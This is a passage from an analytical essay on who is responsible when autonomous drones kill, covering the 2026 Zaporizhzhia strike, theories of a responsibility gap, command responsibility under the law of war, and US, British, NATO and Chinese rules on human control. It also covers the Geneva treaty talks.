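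The deaths are inferred, because nobody filmed the attack. The unit sent piloted drones to look at the area afterwards. They found a couple of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, and the scene resembled the results of ordinary Ukrainian drone strikes, according to *Potrjeno* (2026). That resemblance is weak evidence, because ordinary drones were killing soldiers on the same front. Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* describes him as the supplier of the technology, while *Potrjeno* reports him as saying that the drones were not his company's. The date is also uncertain. He said the test took place two years earlier, which means 2024, but also placed it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

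Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister and a better-placed source, supports the general claim. He told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It is unclear whether he meant this test.

Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to identify and confirm each target. If that rule already applied at the time, somebody waived or broke it, and no public account identifies who. The test would raise few legal questions if it killed only soldiers who were still fighting, since killing them is generally lawful in war. But a drone that attacks everything it recognises might also attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and without video nobody could have told afterwards whether it had.

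### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked filling stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city near the southern front. One of them was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that carries an explosive charge. It failed to clear an apartment building next to a station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Early reports put the death toll at two, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

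The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone's onboard software had picked its final target. The table sorts the parts of that account by the evidence for each, and draws mostly on Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone killed three people beside a filling station | Ukrainian officials and The New York Times | Confirmed |
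| Other Molniyas sent to Zaporizhzhia carried small Nvidia computers | Reporters photographed two, and Nvidia recognised its Jetson Orin model | Confirmed |
| The fatal drone also had such a computer, and no antenna | Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreck | Plausible, but the newspaper did not show this wreck |
| Its code listed kinds of objects to attack | Ukrainian experts who read the unencrypted module | Depends on those experts |
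| It was heading for propane tanks | The list of objects and the drone's destination | Inferred |

Reuters could not independently verify the reports, according to Irtafax's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю* (2026).

The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but it does not show that software selected the target. These drones would need a camera and a computer even without autonomous targeting, because they have no satellite navigation and find their way by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends entirely on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

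Even if that description is right, the label "fully autonomous" is open to argument. Operators had sent the drone to a specific station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. If the station was the target and the software chose only which part of it to hit, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, but if the station was just the place to start looking, it was an autonomous weapon. In either case, the three people died because the drone flew into a wall, not because of its choice of target, and a poorly piloted drone might have hit the same building.

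### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about learning machines in general. In outline, he argued:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it.
2. A machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change while it is working, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control it.
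3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. For some of the harm such machines cause, then, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur paper, applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagined an aircraft that decides by itself to bomb soldiers who have surrendered, and considered who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and they could not foresee all its choices. The commanding officer took a risk, but the more the machine decides, the less the officer's orders determine what it does. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but whom it would be wrong to punish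 as adults. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

The second premise fits the Molniya poorly. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russian AI drones usually run a standard image-recognition network called YOLOv5. Most such systems are static, meaning they learn from a fixed set of data before use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes these from systems that keep learning in use, and says that neither incident involved a weapon already adapting to battlefield data.

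The makers of a static system can measure how often it is wrong by showing it thousands of pictures, although they can't predict which picture it will get wrong next. Gunners similarly know how widely their shells scatter but not where the next one will land, yet people still think someone is responsible for artillery fire. Sparrow could defend his argument by replying that he had much more independent machines in mind, but then it does not yet cover the drones in use.

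#### The person who launches answers

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, because the harm would not have happened if they had not released it. That cannot be enough by itself to make them responsible, since a factory owner could also have prevented the harm by not making the drone. His argument is much stronger when the people launching the weapon know the risk. If they release it knowing that they can't tell what it will attack, they can fairly be blamed. Kokhanovskyy's remark that everything in the area would be dead describes a result that the people launching the drones expected.

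The hard case for this view is a careful launch of a well-tested weapon that then makes a freak mistake. Probably nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a bomb's fin breaks and the bomb lands on a house. Defenders of the responsibility gap think the cases differ because the machine selected its victim, so there seems to be a wrong that nobody committed. Critics would call it an accident. The families have a claim to compensation either way.

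#### Several people share it

Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), divides responsibility between the developers, who determine what the weapon can do, and the people in the chain of command, who determine where and when it does it. This is a realistic description of how such attacks happen, but each person's share may be too small for anyone to act on. That happened after the Patriot shootdowns, when no senior officer or developer answered publicly for either loss. Dividing responsibility works better when an armed force does it beforehand, for instance by making one office answerable for the error rate it certifies and one commander answerable for the area where the weapon is used.

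#### Somebody accepts it in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), suggest that a person of high standing could agree in advance to be responsible for whatever the machine does, even without having caused it. Navies already do something close to this. The captain of the USS Fitzgerald lost his command over a collision that happened while he was asleep, and he knew when he took command that he would be held responsible for the ship.

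The objection is that signing a form does not make anyone guilty. An officer who volunteers may only be consenting to become a moral crumple zone, and a criminal court cannot convict people for harm they did not intend and could not foresee. But an officer who has signed can still lose the post, and will probably ask harder questions about the weapon before signing. The arrangement is fair only if the officer can also refuse to let the weapon be used.

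### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is the best-known legal doctrine for holding superiors responsible for a killing by a subordinate. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches of the law of war. Under Article 86, superiors are not excused for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally liable on similar terms.

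A court therefore has to find that a subordinate committed a crime, that a superior had effective control over that subordinate, that the superior had knowledge of the crime or something close to it, and that the superior failed to prevent or punish it. In June 2026 Ukraine's security service named ten Russian drone operators as suspects over attacks on civilians in Kherson (Алєксєєв, 2026, *СБУ оголосила підозру 10 російським операторам дронів, які атакували цивільних у Херсоні*). A commander who watched recordings of his crews hunting civilians like this and did nothing would be liable, even if he never gave an order or flew a drone himself.

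The treaties differ on what a commander must have known. Under the Protocol, the commander must have had some information that pointed to the crime. The Rome Statute also covers a commander who "should have known", which could include one who deliberately avoided looking at the recordings.

If software replaces the crew, most of this no longer applies. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which a program does not have, so when it attacks a civilian, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. Nor can the commander punish the software. Courts could stretch the doctrine and treat the machine as a soldier, but they would then be convicting a commander of failing to prevent a crime that nobody committed.

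Command responsibility still applies when the subordinates are people. If a launch crew releases search-and-attack drones over a city without caring what they hit, the crew may be committing a crime, and a commander who knows and does nothing is liable.

### Liability for planning and launching

Article 57 of the Protocol also places duties directly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the drone has no link, they must do all of this before launch, because nobody can call off the attack afterwards. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

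Breaking these duties is not always a crime. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, held that this includes recklessness. The Rome Statute normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A crew that knew its drones might dive into homes could be guilty under the first standard but not the second. This difference matters more than usual with autonomous weapons, because the people who release them often know the risk without knowing the outcome.

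Ukrainian prosecutors already pursue people for attacks in which nobody steered the weapon. They named the deputy commander of a battalion-sized Russian unit as a suspect for ordering Geran-2 attack drones to strike energy sites at preset coordinates, according to UNN's *Наказував бити по енергетичній та газотранспортній інфраструктурі України*. Their case rests on the order, so the same approach should work for the Zaporizhzhia drone if a person chose the station as its destination.

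When a person flies the drone, investigators can name suspects further down the chain of command. In November they named a crew chief from Rubikon, the Russian drone centre, as a suspect over three attacks on the city of Sumy that killed two civilians, according to InternetUA's *СБУ заочно повідомила підозру начальнику російських дронарів* (2026). Investigators made these accusations in the suspects' absence, and no court has tested them.

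### Who might answer for Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over the strike for violating the laws of war together with murder, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). Whether the strike was legal depends first on whether the station was a lawful target. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Fuel for an army would qualify, but a station that sells petrol to motorists normally would not. 24 Канал reported that Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces, says soldiers do not usually refuel at such stations. He speaks for one side, and Russia could answer that soldiers did refuel at this one.

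If it was an ordinary station, whoever knowingly chose it as the target ordered an attack on a civilian object, and the software hardly affects the blame. If the station was supplying the army, it was a lawful target. The question would then be whether the attackers took proper precautions, and the drone's reliability would matter a great deal.

| Who | Likely to answer if | The missing fact |
|---|---|---|
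| Launch crew | They knew the station was civilian, or knew the drone might strike people nearby and did not care | What their officers told them about the target and the software |
| Commander | He ordered an attack on a civilian station, or let crews continue after unlawful strikes | Who gave the order, and what reports he had seen |
| Planner | He sent the drone past homes although he knew it often failed to clear obstacles | The drone's crash rate in tests and earlier attacks |
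| Developer | He trained the software to help attack civilian sites, or hid its failures from its users | Who he was, and what he knew about its use |
| Russian state | Its forces broke the law of war | Whether the station was a military target, or whether the precautions were inadequate |

There is stronger evidence of what the responsible commander knew than of who he was. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russian forces used AI-guided V2U drones, an earlier type, against filling stations in Kharkiv in May. Ukraine dates the first tests of AI Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia to the same month. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov wrote on 3 July, three days before the deaths, that Russia was using them there "en masse". Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian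 strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region* (2026) reports that Russia destroyed 37 stations belonging to a single Ukrainian group in the first seven months of the year. A Russian commander in that sector would find it hard to claim he did not know of such attacks. He could more plausibly claim he did not know how badly the software flew.

Nobody has publicly identified the commander or the crew. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments named the 50th "Varyag" Brigade as the main user of the AI Molniya and said Rubikon was operating alongside it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Voloshyn also blamed Varyag for some of the strikes on stations. Neither statement ties this drone to a particular unit. Varyag belongs to the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief, Vladimir Putin, so even if it launched the drone, the order may have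 come from the brigade, the regional commander it was supporting, or Moscow.

A planner's responsibility depends mostly on numbers that only the Russian side could have. Suppose tests had shown that the drone hits an obstacle on one approach in 20. It flew in a group of about six, and a group that size would then have at least one crash about a quarter of the time. A planner who knew this and sent the group past an apartment block in the morning could not call the crash unforeseeable, though he could if the rate was one in 10,000.

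The developer is harder to hold liable. Under the Rome Statute, a person who supplies the means for a crime is generally liable only if they did so for the purpose of assisting it. Training software to find propane tanks may suggest that purpose, but such tanks also stand at military depots. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that Russian drone innovation tends to start outside the formal defence industry and to grow once it has proved effective in battle, so the developer may be a few engineers working closely with the units. In that case developer and user are hard to separate, and the engineers may well have known what the stations were. Nvidia's connection to the attacks is much more remote. It makes a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars, says the product is not available in Russia, and cannot track resales.

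### The state, and war torts

Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and if it violates the law of war it must pay compensation where the case demands it. If Russian forces launched the drone and the attack was unlawful, Russia owes reparation, regardless of which officer gave the order or whether software selected the tank.

Compensation from Russia would be hard to get. No international court can simply order Russia to pay, because most such courts need a state's consent. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, has set up a register that records claims for damage in Ukraine but does not pay them. Russia is also responsible only if it broke international law, so under the present rules it would owe the three families nothing if the target was lawful and the planners took reasonable care.

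Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed filling this gap with "war torts", modelled on the civil law under which people sue for injuries. Her 2016 article *War Torts* argues that autonomous weapons may commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. States would be liable for these violations even when no individual was guilty of a crime. Her 2022 article with the same main title proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

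The earlier proposal would require the Zaporizhzhia families to show a serious violation but not anyone's state of mind. The later one would require them to show only that Russia's attack caused the deaths, which is the best-documented fact in the case. The responsibility gap would still exist in the philosophers' sense, because paying compensation is not the same as deserving blame, but it would no longer leave the victims uncompensated.

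There are good reasons to doubt Crootof's compensation scheme. States that refuse to pay for unlawful attacks are unlikely to agree to pay for lawful ones, and a rich army might pay compensation instead of taking more care. The scheme is meant to work alongside criminal law, which would limit the second risk, and it would give armies a financial reason to prefer weapons that make fewer mistakes. Campaigners want a treaty on the weapons themselves, which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged before states met in November.

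### The records an inquiry would need

For Zaporizhzhia the investigators have the wreck and the attackers have the paperwork. The module contained the terrain pictures and the list of targets, but could not show who had approved them. To fill in the table above, an inquiry would need:

- **The order:** who approved the attack, what the target was, and why they thought it was military.
- **The release:** who launched which drone, from where and at what time, and which commander had authority over the crew at that moment.
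- **The limits:** the area the drone could search, how long it could go on searching, and what it would do if it found nothing.
- **The software:** the version, the kinds of object it could attack, how certain it had to be, and its results in tests.
- **What people knew:** reports of civilians in the area, earlier crashes, and the weather.
- **The outcome:** what anyone checked afterwards, and whom they told.

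The time limit determines how much ground somebody should have checked for civilians. In the Ukrainian test, the drones flew three to five kilometres in ten minutes. If one strayed outside its area and kept flying at that speed for five more minutes, it could reach any point within 1.5 to 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 7 to 20 square kilometres. In ten minutes it could reach four times that area, about 28 to 79 square kilometres.

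A drone without a link can't report what it is doing, so investigators depend on the wreck. They could read the Zaporizhzhia module because it was not encrypted. Beskrestnov found that another AI Molniya carried a circuit meant to destroy the drone if anyone opened the top cover, so investigators may learn less from later wrecks. The records therefore have to exist before launch, and a headquarters outside the launching unit should keep a copy.

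Such records can be used as evidence against the army that keeps them, and some commanders would rather have none. A military justice system could discourage this by presuming, in disciplinary cases, that a commander who releases a drone without a record has approved whatever it attacks. Criminal courts could not convict on that presumption alone, but it would give commanders a strong reason to keep records.

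## Government rules on human control of autonomous weapons

The law of war applies to whoever released the drone over Zaporizhzhia, but it has no special rules for weapons that select their own targets. Some governments have written such rules for their own forces. The American and British rules are much clearer about who approves a weapon than about who is responsible for its use.

### The American directive

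The most detailed published rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in US defence policy before the 2023 revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Pentagon officials still use it. One said in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

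The directive requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The United States told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the word is flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment does not mean manual control. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

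A flexible standard makes sense for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons without clarifying it. Since the directive sets no minimum, officials could call almost any amount of judgment appropriate.

Other requirements are more concrete. Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must clearly show operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. The Patriot system's controls in 2003 would probably not have met this requirement, because an order to ready the launchers could cause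 one to fire.

### Who approves a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the three officials are the same at both stages.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they check, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgment and keeps attacks within set limits, test plans exist, and lawyers have done a preliminary review |
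| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Realistic tests are complete, training is adequate, engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon, someone will monitor it in use, and lawyers have done a full review |

Fielding means making a weapon available for operations, even if it is officially a prototype. A unit can therefore test an unapproved drone in an exercise but may not use it in operations.

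A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, differ substantially from those covered by the officials' approval. An update that makes a drone turn more smoothly would be unlikely to qualify, while one that adds trucks to a list of tanks might. When software changes every few weeks, the number of reviews depends heavily on the interpretation of "substantially". The armed service that owns the weapon interprets the word first, because it has to submit the weapon for review.

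Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The second and third exceptions cover only weapons that attack equipment. Under them, the Navy would not need a senior review to put an automatic gun on an uncrewed ship to shoot down drones, provided a person supervises the gun. It would need a review if the gun selected the crews of small boats as targets.

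The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. The targeting software Maven seems to be in the last group, so it needs no senior review under the directive, although it probably influences many more strikes than any autonomous weapon the United States owns.

Any of the four officials in the table can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the rest of the directive, so the weapon must still allow human judgment and its users must still obey the law of war. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed.

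### Duties below the Pentagon

The directive assigns the remaining duties according to the American division between preparing forces and using them. The services design and test the weapons, train the operators and certify that training. The combatant commanders must use each weapon in the ways for which it was tested and approved. They must also prevent any use or modification that requires senior approval the weapon doesn't have.

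The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. This covers a corps commander, a battalion commander and the soldier who presses the button, but the directive does not specify how they would share the blame if all three were slightly careless. It also assigns no duties to any particular echelon below the combatant commanders and sets no limit on how many machines one person may direct.

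Recent evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own rules on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four projects said the requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, which the directive requires for autonomous weapons that go through senior review. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. A staff shortage is clearer evidence of a problem. The division that teaches the department about these tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only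 three posts by February 2026.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version it has not released.

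The memorandum, as Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it, requires the directive to be reviewed every year and autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command. It also requires contracts that stop companies from disabling important systems without the government's approval. "Commanders at every level" remain personally accountable, but in the summary this provision follows a ban on AI that censors speech, embeds ideological bias or enables unauthorised surveillance, so it is unclear whether it covers attacks on the wrong target.

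Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later about the short deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) argued that weaker testing would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick a badly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, to get that country's government to expel American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had anyone assigned to analyse civilian harm.

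Other critics object to the definitions. Just Security argues that the directive needs an update rather than an overhaul, because people conflate its terms and its categories fit new kinds of target groups and platforms poorly. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which also determines who must approve them, is the hardest to apply. The directive counts a homing munition that locks on to its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that it will see only targets that a person selected. That test was workable for a missile whose seeker is on for only a few seconds, but a drone that searches for half an hour sees far more, and no tactic can guarantee what will enter its view. Whether the drone needs approval from three senior officials may therefore depend on the plan of attack.

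A definition based on how long and how far a weapon searches would be harder to get round. It would also bring some existing weapons under review, so an administration trying to speed up deployment is unlikely to adopt it.

The military's doctrine is already moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. The guidance describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

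### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the annual defence policy act, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would put the directive's review process and its "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove them by rewriting a policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also give the phrase more content. Weapons would have to:

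- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

Under the draft, commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record might have drawn attention to Patriot's misclassifications before 2003. The draft would also forbid AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

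The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted most of these provisions from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The main weakness of the committee's bill is enforcement. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to check that the weapons work, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

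None of this is law yet, and the proposed robotics command is not the only provision that could drop out of the final act.

### Britain and NATO

British policy used to promise human control of weapons and now promises human involvement. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence's position was that people would always control British weapons. That year its doctrine centre published a concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming*, which argued that the armed forces that best combined people with machines would gain an advantage. The note was exploratory and not binding, and it did not assign responsibility to any particular rank.

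Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. In practice this is close to the American position, though Britain says weapons without such involvement would be unacceptable.

A directive of November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, set out procedures for applying the policy. Each main defence organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, has to appoint a senior officer who is accountable for its responsible use of AI. Projects have to assess their ethical risks, and riskier ones need approval from higher up. Britain names a responsible person in each service, whereas the American directive relies on a few officials at the Pentagon. The British officer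 is accountable for how the service develops and manages its AI, but if a captain in Estonia sends a drone after the wrong vehicle, blame depends on the ordinary chain of command and the law of war.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle of responsibility and accountability requires "clear human responsibility" but does not specify who is responsible. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance could hardly go further, because its members keep legal authority over their own troops.

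Differences between national rules cause trouble in a multinational brigade. Suppose a Dutch brigade commander asks an American battalion to release drones, using intelligence from a British headquarters. Three sets of national rules apply to that one attack. NATO's principles require somebody to be clearly responsible, but the three governments have to agree among themselves who it is, preferably before a war begins.

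### China

China's published position depends on a narrow definition. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that a lethal autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. No person intervenes or controls it during the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures indiscriminately, whatever the conditions.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

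Almost no weapon that an army would want has all five characteristics. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable". It treated others as acceptable if people always control them, can suspend them at any time, and can use them in line with the law of war. China could therefore support a ban on the first group without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. In its 2021 paper on military AI, it similarly asked states to keep weapons under human control. The papers assign these duties to states and people in general, not to commanders at any echelon.

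China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare", in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command, as approaching. Chinese officers usually call this "intelligentised" war. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college in Nanjing, predicted that humans would eventually be unable to keep up with the battlefield and would have to leave most decisions to machines. Sparrow and Henschke examined the same argument in the West, and American targeting guidance now contains a milder form of it.

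Writing by individual officers is not policy, and there are reasons to think the Chinese army would be slow to give up human control. A commander shares authority with a political officer, and Communist Party committees take major decisions collectively. A party that controls its officers this closely has an obvious reason to distrust software that acts alone. On the other hand, software has no political opinions and might seem more reliable than a battalion commander. Public sources do not show which view has prevailed in the army. Shared authority also makes it harder to identify one person responsible for a machine, since two people and a committee may have approved its use.

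### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013. It means that a person must have real control over an attack. A soldier who clicks "approve" every few seconds without seeing the evidence would not meet the standard, and neither would the "warm body" that Hawley described at the Patriot console.

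Two people who shaped the American directive wrote one of the clearest accounts of this rival standard. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012, according to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), and Michael Horowitz was responsible for the 2023 revision. In a 2015 primer they proposed three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
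- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

The American directive covers the third component thoroughly, through its rules on testing, training and controls, and touches on the first. The standards differ most on the second. The directive requires users to obey the law but sets no minimum for what they must know about a target at the moment of attack.

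A second difference is that judgment can end when a person makes a decision, while control usually lasts as long as the weapon is acting. The United States objects that no gunner controls a shell after firing it, and nobody thinks artillery unlawful for that reason. A weapon that can recognise a tank may also serve the commander's purpose better than a shell that can't. This is a good argument against requiring a person to watch every weapon to the end, but it is weaker for a weapon that searches for a long time. A shell lands within a minute or so near the place the gunner chose, while the gunner's information is still fresh.

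Defenders of meaningful human control often accept that people can exercise it in advance, through tight limits on place, time and targets. The two sides then nearly agree about many weapons. They still disagree about whether the limits should be binding, and whether a weapon without adequate limits should be illegal even if its owner thinks its use appropriate.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed such limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

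The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has recommended since 2021 a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people directly. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons' types of target, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which they are used, for example by excluding places where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement to the review conference in Geneva on 18 November, the ICRC urged states to "act now" to preserve meaningful human control.

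The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Instead, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a treaty was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

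The UN talks are now meant to produce an instrument, but nobody has promised that it will be binding. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations before the conference but failed to win consensus.

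Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably have enough countries, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. But the United States and Russia never joined either of the earlier treaties, and Ukraine moved to suspend the mine treaty during the war. A treaty without the main makers of autonomous weapons would not have applied to the drone in Zaporizhzhia, though it could still put pressure on companies and allies.

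### One hour without a link

Suppose a battalion commander learns that enemy armour is using a stretch of farmland five kilometres long and four wide. The enemy is jamming every radio frequency, so he releases 20 drones that can operate without a radio link. For an hour they search the area and attack anything their software recognises as a tank or armoured carrier, then they fly home.

Existing law requires him to check for civilians and protected vehicles before he launches. Some armoured carriers are ambulances, and others belong to his own side. The check has to cover everything that could arrive during the hour-long search. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour could enter the area from up to 20 kilometres away, so he would need to know about armoured traffic across roughly 1,600 square kilometres, about 80 times the search area. If the drones searched for ten minutes, he would need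 to know about only about 115 square kilometres.

A battalion might know what is moving in 115 square kilometres, but only a brigade or higher headquarters is likely to know this for 1,600. It would therefore make sense for a battalion commander to authorise short searches and ask a higher headquarters to approve longer ones. None of the rules or proposals links search time to the level of command that authorises it.

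| Rules | What they require here | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Senior approval of the drone for these targets and surroundings, or a waiver; attacks that stay within the hour and the area | The longest permissible search, and whether anyone must be able to recall the drones |
| Senate committee's draft | Supervision, a way to end an attack, and records of how the drones chose targets | Whether a drone out of contact can comply |
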